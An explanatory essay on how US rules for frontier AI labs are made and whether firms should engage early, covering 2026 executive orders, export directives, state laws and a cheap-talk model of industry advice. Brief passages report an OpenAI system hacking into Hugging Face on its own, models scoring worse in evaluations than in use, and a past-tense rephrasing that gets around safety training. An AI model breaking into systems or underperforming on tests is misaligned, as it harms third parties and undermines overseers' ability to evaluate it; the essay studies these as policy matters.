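# Government regulation of AI labs and the risk of rules written without industry input

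## How rules for AI companies are made, and the argument for taking part early

A frontier developer, often called an AI lab, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the usual examples. For years almost no law applied specifically to these companies, but California and New York have now passed laws on frontier models. President Trump signed an executive order about these models on June 2, 2026, and ten days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most powerful models.

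AI companies are often advised to talk to policymakers early, because policymakers will write rules anyway and will write them badly if left to themselves. This engagement argument concerns industry input, which is the information, objections or draft text that affected firms give to rule-writers before a rule is final. An affected firm is any company that must obey the rule, whether or not it helped write it. Parts of the argument are probably common sense, but it combines several claims about politics and expertise, and any of them could be false even if the others are true. It also depends on what kind of rule is coming, because firms have much more opportunity to comment on some kinds than on others.

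### Statutes, agency rules and orders

Congress or a state legislature can bind a frontier developer by passing a statute. The developer can lobby members, testify at hearings, propose amendments and, if the bill passes, ask the governor or president to veto it. Legislators sometimes publish a discussion draft, which is bill text released for feedback before the bill is introduced. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan one from June 2026 that would set up a federal framework for AI and temporarily preempt (override) some state AI laws. But a legislature may pass a bill without hearing from anyone the bill would bind, and courts do not strike down statutes for that reason.

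Firms have more say over agency rules than over statutes, at least on paper. Legislatures tend to write in general terms and leave the detail to an agency, whose rules then bind firms much as a statute does. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 gives everyone, including affected firms, a right to comment on proposed rules through a process known as notice and comment. *Rule making* (2014), the section of the U.S. Code that sets out this process, requires the agency to publish a notice that cites its legal authority and gives either the terms of the proposed rule or a description of the issues. Anyone interested may then send in "written data, views, or arguments." The agency must consider these comments but need not follow them. It must also attach a statement of the rule's basis and purpose to the final version and normally wait at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Hart-Curran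 and Kranz (2026) explain in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* that the agency must respond to significant comments as well. Anyone who thinks the agency broke the procedure can go to court.

The exceptions to notice and comment matter at least as much for AI companies as the procedure itself. An agency may skip the procedure if it finds "good cause" to consider it "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest." The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2016, updated August 2025) concludes from dozens of cases that judges read this exception narrowly. They allowed the aviation regulator to use it for helicopter safety rules issued after seven fatal accidents in nine months. They usually refuse when the agency only speculates about harm or when its own delay created the emergency.

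Agencies often issue major rules (those with the largest economic effects) without proposing them first, even though the grounds for doing so are narrow. They did this for about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010, according to figures cited by the Congressional Research Service. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an audit for Congress, covers 2013 to early 2025 and looks mainly at major interim final rules, which take effect before agencies collect comments. Agencies cited good cause for about 71% of these interim rules.

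A second exception covers rules that involve "a military or foreign affairs function," and the agency does not have to show urgency to use it. The scope of this exception is disputed. Hart-Curran and Kranz describe a 2026 case in which the Justice Department invoked it for a change to immigration appeals. A federal district court rejected the argument because, on the government's theory, practically any immigration rule would have qualified. The government has appealed. ACUS, a federal body that studies agency procedure, has recommended limiting the exception to matters that an executive order requires officials to keep secret, but the broad wording remains in effect.

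That dispute matters less for frontier developers, because export controls have their own exemption. *Administrative procedure* (2024), a U.S. Code provision that Congress passed in 2018, exempts export control decisions from notice and comment and from the 1946 Act's chapter on court review. The president must notify two congressional committees before changing the export regulations, but no one has to notify the companies.

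The executive branch issues the remaining instruments without a vote or a comment period. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it affects companies mostly through what the agencies then do. A directive here means an agency's order to a named company, and it binds that company immediately.

No set procedure determines who gets to give input on an executive order. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the first version of the 2026 order on frontier models was dropped. The draft invited developers to show their models to the government before release, but participation was voluntary and the draft expressly disclaimed any licensing power. The White House called off the May 21 signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to begin, when some company executives were already in the air. David Sacks, a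 venture capitalist who had been the president's AI adviser until March, had telephoned Trump that morning. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) adds that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the draft. So the industry had plenty of input, but its members disagreed. Trump signed a revised order on June 2, with the review period cut from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

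Directives are even more private. Anthropic received what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a license. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly about chip exports to China, but never one this broad. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that these letters do not need the sign-off from other departments that license applications get.

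The distinctions between these instruments are not always clear. In May 2025 Commerce announced by press release that it would not enforce an export rule on AI chips. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the press release was a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress.

### How much of a say

When someone complains that officials wrote a rule "without industry input," then, the complaint could describe several quite different situations. They form a rough scale, from least say to most:

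- No warning. Anthropic received its directive at 5:21pm on June 12, 2026. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and the company had to disable both models for every customer.
- Warning only. On May 19, 2026, two days before the planned signing, a White House office briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI on the coming executive order, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). For a firm with no part in earlier talks, that is notice and not much else.
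- Comment on finished text. The AI chip export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), took effect on January 13, 2025. The bureau accepted comments until May 15, the same day that firms had to start complying with most of it.
- Consultation before drafting. An agency can publish an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, an optional step in which it describes a problem and asks for views before it has settled on any text. The White House did something similar in February 2025, when it asked the public for ideas for its AI Action Plan, a policy document that it published that July.
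- Negotiation of text. From the end of April 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave the White House cyber office feedback and "red lines" on the wording of the draft executive order, TechCentral.ie reported. (Agencies can also do this formally, through negotiated rulemaking, in which they bargain over a draft with the interested parties.)
- Text written by the firm. The AI examples only approach this end of the scale. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a blueprint for federal AI regulation in April 2026, and Gizmodo describes OpenAI and Anthropic lobbying for the state laws they prefer. A legislature that enacted a company's own draft would complete the step.

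Comment on a finished rule is the hardest kind of input to classify. It can be real participation if the agency then revises the rule. But Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a study which found that agencies never issued a final version of about 60% of the interim final rules published since the early 1990s. In those cases, firms commented but the temporary text stayed in force.

A rule can have heavy industry input and still surprise most of the companies that must obey it. The firms that negotiated over the executive order were some of the largest in the field, and according to TechCentral.ie's source, government lawyers asked their representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements at the start. A small developer would have had trouble learning what was in the draft, let alone objecting to it. Skipping notice and comment also removes a protection for small firms. Agencies must ordinarily analyze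 how a proposed rule would affect small businesses, but only when the law requires them to propose the rule first. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its chip rule that it therefore did not have to do this analysis and had not done one.

### The engagement argument in five steps

Spelled out, the case for engaging early runs as follows:

1. Attention grows with visibility, meaning how much the public and officials notice a firm, its products' abilities, or harms linked to them.
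2. That attention produces rules, whether or not firms take part.
3. Rules that officials write without firms' knowledge are worse.
4. Early engagement makes them better.
5. The gain is larger than the cost in lost trust and in regulatory capture, which is industry influence that bends policy against the public interest.

The argument for taking part early depends on its first two steps, which are predictions about politics. If a firm could stop regulation altogether, it would have little reason to help improve it. The events of May 2026 are a problem for the argument on this point, because late engagement worked better than early engagement. The people who telephoned the president objected at the last moment without offering better wording, and the order came back twelve days later with a shorter review period.

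Frazier and Rozenshtein reply with a version of the engagement argument aimed at people who would rather have no rules. They write that the choice in the long run is between regulation that is "contestable today" and regulation that is "indiscriminate and panicked later." Their article appeared on May 26, and the directive to Anthropic followed seventeen days later. The directive fits their prediction fairly well, but it is one case, and Anthropic had supported the earlier order.

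Step 3 also doesn't establish step 4, which needs separate evidence. Even if officials write worse rules when they lack firms' knowledge, firms may not supply that knowledge when asked, because a company chooses what to tell its regulator and has reasons to be selective.

### Worse for whom?

A more basic problem with step 3 is that "worse" could mean worse for the firm or worse for the public. A law that requires a safety test that measures nothing is worse for both, because the developer pays for the test and nobody is any safer. But if the test works, and a developer has to delay a profitable model for three months to fix the problems it found, the firm is worse off and the public may well be better off. In that case, a firm that complains about not being consulted is mostly objecting to the result.

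Officials can also skip consultation in a company's favor. Hart-Curran and Kranz argue that the second Trump administration has used the exceptions mainly to deregulate quickly, for instance by extending compliance deadlines in ways that benefit some regulated industries. In an older case, the Environmental Protection Agency bypassed notice and comment to relieve one manufacturer of a compliance burden sooner, so firms that objected to the rule lost their chance to comment. Mack Trucks, a competitor, sued, and in 2012 a federal appeals court ruled against the agency. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court reasoned that otherwise agencies would have good cause to skip notice and comment whenever a manufacturer found a new regulation costly.

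So step 3 can persuade people outside the company only if it is a claim about the public's interest. If it is about the firm's interest, it is ordinary lobbying advice, which may be good advice but gives an official no reason to meet with the company.

### The Semafor exchange

Three people debated much of this in April 2026 in *Debatable*, published by the news site Semafor (Chalfant, 2026). Nathan Leamer took the industry's side. He is executive director of Build American AI, which is affiliated with Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that favors the AI industry. Leamer called it a "dangerous fantasy" to think that government could regulate AI while keeping its builders at arm's length. He argued that rules written without them would be uninformed and soon obsolete, but accepted that academics, government and voters also have a part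 to play.

Vivek Chilukuri, who leads the technology and national security program at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued that government officials are so far behind that they "often don't know what questions to ask or problems to solve." He said companies know which capabilities and risks are emerging, how well evaluations work, and what is new in training and alignment. That is a much better statement of step 3 than Leamer's, because someone could check it. Chilukuri also conceded a good part of step 5, saying that campaign finance and the revolving door between government and business have undermined the trust the two need to cooperate.

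Jeff Hauser, founder and executive director of the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, wanted AI companies to be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author." But he also said that the government should collect as much information from corporations as it can, which puts him closer to Chilukuri than the framing suggests. He objects to firms writing the rules, but not to officials asking companies questions and then drafting the rules themselves. Leamer argued for having the industry "in the room," which could mean anything from consultation to joint drafting. He appealed to a "long and successful history" of emerging industries helping to shape policy, but did not name an example.

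## Does visibility bring regulation?

Leamer, Chilukuri and Hauser argued over who should shape the rules for AI, which matters only if there will be rules. The engagement argument assumes there will be. Its first two steps are that attention grows with visibility and that attention produces regulation, and the second is less certain than it sounds. In *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Signé (2026) asks why governments take up some policies but never adopt them, a question political scientists have studied in various forms for about fifty years.

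"Visibility" can also mean several things. The public may know the firm, as it has known OpenAI since ChatGPT. Officials may notice what a product can do, even if they have barely heard of its maker. Or the product may hurt someone. Fame gets a company's chief executive invited to hearings, but it doesn't by itself give legislators anything to prohibit. A dangerous capability at least suggests a rule, such as testing the model before release, and a harm usually leaves a victim who wants a rule. ChatGPT made a company and a capability famous in the same week, so the AI record offers some clues about the effects of each kind of visibility but doesn't separate them cleanly.

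### Why attention fades

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American public attention to domestic problems goes through five stages:

1. The pre-problem stage. Something is wrong and a few experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. A dramatic event makes people notice, and they assume that the government could fix the problem quickly if it tried.
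3. Realizing the cost of significant progress. People learn that a fix would take a lot of money, or sacrifices from large groups.
4. Gradual decline of public interest. People get discouraged or bored, and some other issue is usually entering stage 2 by then.
5. The post-problem stage. Interest stays low, with occasional revivals, though any agencies the government created along the way may still be running.

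Downs based this on his impressions of the environmental debate and did not measure anything. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) points out that he also left it unclear whether stage 3, when people learn what a solution costs, comes before or after the government acts. For an affected firm, this order is the most important detail in the model. If a law passes before people learn the cost, there is an agency that remains after they lose interest, but if they learn the cost first, a law may never pass.

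Politicians warned about the harm of restricting AI before Congress had imposed any rules on frontier developers. Speaker of the House Mike Johnson argued in September 2026 that a moratorium on AI development would make the country "lose our edge to China," according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

Peters and Hogwood then tested the cycle. Using the *United States Government Manual*, they coded 2,071 events between March 1933 and July 1982 in which the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. For the environment it was the 1970s, which had 67% of the activity they found in that area, and they found none before the 1960s. The peaks came during or just after the peak of public concern, which is decent evidence for step 2.

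Activity fell after a peak but stayed above its earlier level. In the five areas where Peters and Hogwood compared the two periods, it was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before. The federal government was growing for much of that time, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway, and they admit that a new office does not always mean a new policy. But their data suggest that if a burst of attention lasts long enough to create a regulator, the regulator can remain after the attention fades.

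### Policy windows and disasters

John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* is the usual starting point for explaining how a burst of attention turns into policy. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarizes it as three separate streams: problems competing for officials' attention, solutions that people have already worked out, and politics. The politics stream covers which party holds power, what interest groups want, and what politicians believe the public wants. A policy window is a short period in which someone can join all three streams.

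The framework is popular partly because it is loose, but that looseness also makes it easy to say afterwards that a policy window was open. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, reports complaints that researchers who use the framework don't define or measure its main concepts consistently.

Kingdon's more useful point is that a solution may have to exist before a problem gets attention. As Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain, attention often jumps to the next problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch. They add that most policy windows close unused. When a window does open, legislators turn to existing text. For example, Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that the Great American AI Act, the bipartisan discussion draft of June 2026, takes some of its transparency provisions almost verbatim from SB 53, a 2025 California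 law. A company that disliked that wording would have done better to object in California in 2025 than to wait for Congress.

Kingdon also coined the term "focusing event" for a crisis or symbol that draws attention to a problem. The political scientist Thomas Birkland narrowed the term in 1997 so that researchers could measure it. He defined a potential focusing event as sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals possible future harm, the harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at virtually the same time. He included the word "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand whether an event will change anything.

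Visibility often doesn't bring regulation, but Congress did pass the Oil Pollution Act the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled its oil off Alaska in March 1989. According to the bookseller Woodslane's description of Birkland's *After Disaster*, public outrage over the spill ended a fourteen-year logjam. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, had less concrete results. Its effects were mostly intangible, and nuclear power was already a polarized subject.

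DeLeo and colleagues mention school shootings, which get enormous attention but seldom change policy. On issues with that much conflict, each side heavily promotes its own account of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research showing that policy windows tend to open after repeated experience of the same problem rather than after one-off events. If bad indicators, such as case counts in an epidemic, accumulate fast enough, they can have much the same effect as a single shock.

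### Influence falls as attention rises

Political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied who gets to shape regulation, using the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. The main finding of *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010) is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up," where salience means how much the public cares.

When few voters follow an issue, politicians have no reason to learn it and leave it to committees of experts, many of whom work for the affected firms or owe their seats to them. Journalists also rely on businesspeople for explanations and quotes. Once voters care, a politician can gain by opposing the companies. The book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* gives the example of the accounting industry, which the 2011 review *Quiet politics* highlights. Accountants' conflicts of interest were a dull technical matter until the energy company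 Enron collapsed, after which the profession's usual methods of persuasion largely stopped working.

A much larger study found a similar pattern. According to an article in American Affairs, Mark Smith examined more than two thousand issues on which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, one of the biggest spenders on lobbying, took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless the public agreed with it. The issues that unite all of business are often ones that voters care about too.

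If Culpepper is right, a firm becomes less able to shape rules just as rules become likely. This is a better reason to engage early than officials' ignorance, because it would apply even if officials were well informed. But legislators have little reason to write rules before the public is paying attention, so a firm may spend years influencing a text that never gets used. Engaging that early also means using influence when voters are least able to check it.

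Culpepper revisited the thesis after a decade of populist politics in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) and found that loud politics also divides companies from each other. When British banks realized after the financial crisis that the government was going to impose structural reforms, each started worrying about its own position. Culpepper suggests that governments can play divided firms off against one another.

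AI companies have split largely on their own, as they did over the 2026 executive order. Anthropic and OpenAI were on the same side in that dispute, but in September they disagreed about a bill under negotiation in the Senate Commerce Committee. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the bill's strongest supporter, while Anthropic worried that it would let the industry police itself.

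Culpepper also found that private deals survive publicity, and he writes that populist parties in power are no more averse to them than other parties. The calls to President Trump in May fit this well, since AI was by then a prominent public issue. A company with that kind of access, which most companies lack, has less to fear from publicity than Culpepper's rule would suggest.

### Counting bills

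OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. On May 16, 2023, its CEO, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should regulate AI and proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. Congress did not create such an agency, despite OpenAI's visibility and Altman's support.

Washington's response produced little lasting regulation. President Biden issued an executive order on AI oversight in 2023, and Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate working group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but there was little follow-up, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

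State legislatures responded much more. MultiState, a government relations firm that tracks state bills, published the longest series of counts in its *2025 State of State AI Policy* and on an overview page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. Two counts cover part of 2026. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) cites a March tally by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), and Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts laws up to July 1.

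| Year | State AI bills introduced | Enacted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | fewer than 200 | no figure | MultiState |
| 2024 | 634 | 99 | MultiState |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | MultiState |
| 2026 | more than 800 by March 20 | 109 by July 1 | Free State Foundation; Tech Policy Press |

The number of bills nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, but the number of laws rose by only 45%, so the share that passed fell from about 16% to 12%. Introducing a bill takes little effort, and it lets a legislator show concern about something in the news even if the bill doesn't pass.

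The totals also depend heavily on what the tracker counts as an AI bill. MultiState counted 1,208 in 2025. NCSL counted 589 that year dealing with the private sector, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*. *The State of State AI* (2025), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, covers only measures that could affect how private companies develop or deploy AI. It lists 210, of which 20 passed.

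Even the figure of 20 is too high for a frontier developer, because Bullock names only three state laws on the safety of frontier models, in California, New York and Illinois. By comparison, the trackers' totals for 2024 through mid-2026 add up to roughly 350 AI laws.

The growth is real, since NCSL's narrower count rose almost sevenfold from 86 in 2023. But states passed laws slightly more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, even though AI was far more prominent. The legislative calendar may be part of the reason, since many legislatures were already winding down in March, before the year's biggest AI news, and most had finished by July. The Trump administration was also trying to stop states from passing AI laws.

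### Mythos and the White House

That news came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with cyber capabilities well beyond those of earlier models. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, calls the change in the administration's attitude remarkable. For months officials had dismissed the idea that AI threatened national security, and their main response to AI had been to try to override state safety laws. After Mythos they talked about balancing innovation with safety and even considered requiring licenses before release, modeled on drug approval.

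The Mythos announcement quickly led to government action. The June executive order set up a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to evaluate the offensive cyber capabilities of frontier models. The directive to Anthropic followed ten days later. In Congress, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would preempt state AI laws. He finally persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the Mythos announcement had motivated her.

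At least in Washington, a capability prompted more government action in about two months than OpenAI's fame had in three years. This is only one case, and probably a favorable one, because the government already employs thousands of people to deal with hacking. If a model were equally good at manipulating voters, for example, no agency comparable to the NSA would be ready to take charge of it.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had been skeptical of AI safety concerns before Mythos. Bullock saw no public sign that his views had changed since, although Lutnick's department sent the directive.

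The change in the White House can also be explained largely without public opinion. Downs and Culpepper both wrote about attention from voters, but an official can act on a technical report about a model that most voters have never heard of. Step 1 of the engagement argument treats voters and officials as a single audience. A developer that keeps out of the newspapers may still be highly visible to the agencies that matter most to it. Developers also control some of their own visibility, as Anthropic did when it announced Mythos.

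### September 2026

One of OpenAI's systems hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, on its own. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, responded in August by asking that the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on frontier AI, include language on containing models. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he wanted a committee to take up the bill in September. Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opened an investigation of OpenAI early that month.

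By the weekend of September 12, Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and xAI's Elon Musk were all calling for more government oversight. The risks of AI were by then very visible, with famous companies involved, a demonstrated capability, a real incident, and chief executives warning of catastrophe on television and in print.

Trump called the issue a "hoax." Johnson said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, saw no legislation close to a vote. Roll Call reported that Republican senators hardly discussed AI regulation at their weekly lunch.

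Members of Congress were pursuing several bills. One from Obernolte and Trahan would make large developers publish safety frameworks and would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, which put off some Democrats and safety advocates. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models. A third bill would require a "kill switch." Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on another with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. It built on legislation that cleared a committee in the previous Congress but went no further.

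None of these proposals had enough support to reach the floor by mid-September. Bullock had called the Obernolte–Trahan draft a true bipartisan compromise, "which means that everyone hates it." In Kingdon's terms, there were, if anything, too many solutions, and nobody had built a majority behind any of them.

The episode also fits poorly with Culpepper's theory. At the height of the debate, leading Republicans wanted to give the industry a larger role. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected Trump's "hoax" talk but still thought companies should first work out how to regulate themselves, and that Congress could then put some of it into law. But the companies had asked for oversight and did not get it, which does not suggest business power. Culpepper based his theory on firms that wanted the government to leave them alone.

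September is weaker evidence against step 2 than it looks, for two reasons. First, Congress took about seventeen months to pass an oil spill law after the Exxon Valdez, and by September only five months had gone by since Mythos. Second, nothing comparable to the Exxon Valdez has happened with AI. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and ABC News recalls how fast Congress moved in the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. Both harmed millions of people immediately. A break-in at one technology company alarms specialists but leaves no visible damage to show on the news, and in that respect it is closer to Three Mile Island.

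The midterm elections of November 3 may have added to the demand for a statute. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) writes that members of the incoming Congress have shown an appetite for heavy-handed AI rules, but that any bill has to survive a presidential veto. Londono, who works for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, hopes the threat of a veto will lead to a light-touch law. The result could also be no law at all, since overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers and Trump's term runs until January 2029.

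### Where the pressure goes when Congress stalls

AI companies can face legal consequences even while Congress is stalled. State legislatures turned some of the attention into binding law, including the three frontier safety laws. State attorneys general and injured customers can also sue under consumer protection and liability laws that long predate ChatGPT. A lawsuit can change how a company behaves without any new rule, though the company at least gets to defend itself.

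Executive action is the greater worry for a developer. In the September posts where he dismissed the need for AI legislation, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong president, and that "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" The June directive supports his claim about existing power, since it used export control powers that predate frontier AI. In Bullock's account, the government seemed to have been caught by surprise and improvised, with no due process for Anthropic.

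This suggests a different version of step 2. Visibility does not reliably bring legislation, and most federal AI bills since 2022 have not become law. It does seem to bring government action of some kind, and when Congress is deadlocked, more of that action comes through orders and directives, over which firms have the least say. A statute binds obscure developers as well as famous ones, but a directive has to be addressed to someone, and the June 12 letter went to Anthropic, whose model had been widely discussed in Washington since April. Johnson's invitation to self-regulate would not have protected the company from it.

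## What firms know that rule-writers do not, and how far they can be believed

Step 3 of the engagement argument is that officials in any branch of government will decide badly what a rule should say if they lack firms' knowledge. In the Semafor exchange, Chilukuri said that companies know which capabilities are emerging and how well evaluations work. That is a claim about information asymmetry, meaning that the firm knows facts the rule-writer needs and cannot easily check. A company with money at stake can therefore slant its answers.

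### What a developer knows first

A frontier developer knows what its unreleased models can do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review guided by more than 100 experts, states that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those available to the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that officials have trouble finding out about these systems because a model that only employees use doesn't generate the user reports, press coverage and outside research that a released product does. Regulators therefore can't work out for themselves that such a model exists, let alone what it can do. Companies also often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, so outsiders may never see the least restricted form of a model they use every day.

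Developers also know how their models did on internal evaluations, what safety problems came up during training, and what training data they used. They keep much of this private. Bengio and colleagues accept that there are legitimate reasons to keep training data secret, including security and intellectual property, but point out that secrecy can also hide the use of unlicensed material. The new state laws reduce the gap only a little. According to Kwon and Casper, California and New York require confidential summaries of the risks from internal use but not the underlying test data, and neither law provides for independent verification of the summaries. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies report on internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, which suggests how much outsiders are missing.

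Outsiders can learn more about failure modes, at least after a model is on the market. Researchers discovered, for example, that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense could get around a model's safety training. Anyone with an account can try that. But the developer has the logs, which are the main record of how people use a system and how it responds. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven advantages that developers and deployers have over people who request evidence from them, including logs, internal documentation, computing power and analysis tools. Outsiders can't overcome these advantages by building a comparable model, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

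Compliance costs are harder to classify. A company knows roughly how many engineers a required test would occupy and how long it would delay a release. But if the rule would change how the company trains its models, the company is also guessing. Officials can make their own estimate or ask a competitor that already runs a similar test, and they probably should, because cost is where an affected firm has the most obvious reason to exaggerate.

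Developers also can't answer many of the questions rule-writers would like to ask them. Bengio and colleagues report that developers can't always predict what a new model will do, can't reliably explain its outputs, and can't give firm numerical assurances that it will avoid a particular harm. Models sometimes perform worse in evaluations than elsewhere. Good benchmark scores don't guarantee good behavior in use either. Models that researchers had tuned to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than more reliable models, but scored about the same on benchmarks. So an official who asks whether a model is safe may get a sincere but wrong answer. Rule-writers also need to know things that AI labs have no special knowledge of, such as how a hospital would use the model or what existing law covers.

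### Advice from an interested party

Suppose the developer does know the answer. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much an adviser can tell a decision-maker when the two want somewhat different things. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk: the adviser can say anything without direct penalty, and the decision-maker can't check it.

Suppose a law requires safety testing for models above some level of capability. An official sets the threshold on a scale from 0 (test everything) to 1 (test almost nothing). The right threshold depends on a fact that only the developer knows, and the official considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The official's loss from a mistake is the square of the distance between the chosen threshold and the right one. The developer always wants a threshold higher than the right one by a fixed amount, b,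 which is called the "bias" in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare.

Suppose b is 0.05 and the truth is 0.40. If the official believed the developer's number, the developer would say 0.45 and get what it wants. The official can foresee this and subtract 0.05. Because the developer would then say 0.50, and so on, no exact number is believable.

A vaguer statement can be believed. If the official considers only which of a few ranges the truth is in, the developer has to claim the next range up to exaggerate, and that may overshoot what it wants. The official responds to a reported range by picking its midpoint. For the arrangement to be stable, a developer whose true value lies exactly on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between their midpoints, which makes each range 4b wider than the one below it.

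With b at 0.05, each range is 0.2 wider than the last, and three of them fit:

- Low: the truth is between 0 and 0.13, and the official sets the threshold at about 0.07.
- Middle: the truth is between 0.13 and 0.47, and the official chooses 0.30.
- High: the truth is between 0.47 and 1, and the official chooses about 0.73.

Four ranges wouldn't fit. Even if the first had no width, the others would need 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to more than 1.

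With no advice, the official would choose 0.5, with an expected squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083. Three messages cut that error to about 0.016. The table shows the most informative equilibrium (a pattern of talking and listening that neither side gains by abandoning) for several sizes of bias.

| Bias (b) | Messages | Cut-offs | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 |
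| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

At 0.25 the developer conveys nothing, even though it knows the exact answer and its preferred threshold is only a quarter of the scale away from the official's. These are also best cases. As lecture notes from Columbia University point out for a similar game, there is always a "babbling" equilibrium too, in which the listener expects noise and the speaker therefore has no reason to provide anything else. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem itself is correct.)

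The ranges are narrowest at the end of the scale that the developer likes least. A developer would say "the threshold should be very low" only if the true value were below 0.13, whereas "high" leaves more than half the scale open. An official should therefore learn more when a company admits that its model is dangerous than when it says the risks are overblown.

The developer also loses from not being believed. In this example, its expected loss is always the official's error plus b squared. With three messages, that loss is about 0.018. If the developer could commit to telling the truth before learning what it was, its loss would be 0.0025. So a company may have selfish reasons to accept checks on what it says, such as audits or government testing.

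Nobody can measure b for a real company, and it surely varies by question. A developer and the government may want almost the same thing when deciding how to stop foreign hackers from stealing a model, but they may disagree sharply about whether a test should delay a release by three months. It makes more sense to ask how far to believe a company on a particular question than whether the company is trustworthy.

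### Evidence and rivals

Officials can do much better when a company has evidence they can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with one that began with Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. In the threshold example, suppose the developer has a test result that reveals the truth and can either show it or keep quiet. The official can treat silence as a sign of the worst possible result and set the threshold at 0. Any developer with a better result will want to show it, so the official learns everything.

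This only works if the official knows that the result exists. Suppose a developer simply wants the highest threshold it can get, and the official thinks there is an even chance that it ran the test. Silence could then mean a bad result or no result. The developer will show any result above about 0.41 and hide the rest, and an official who hears nothing will set the threshold at about 0.41. The official still learns more than from cheap talk, which would reveal nothing if it came from such a developer, but won't see the alarming results.

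An official who doesn't know that a model exists can't draw any conclusion from a company's failure to mention it, which is why Kwon and Casper's point about internal models matters. A requirement to disclose which evaluations a company has run would help even if the results stayed private, because the official would know which results the company had not shared.

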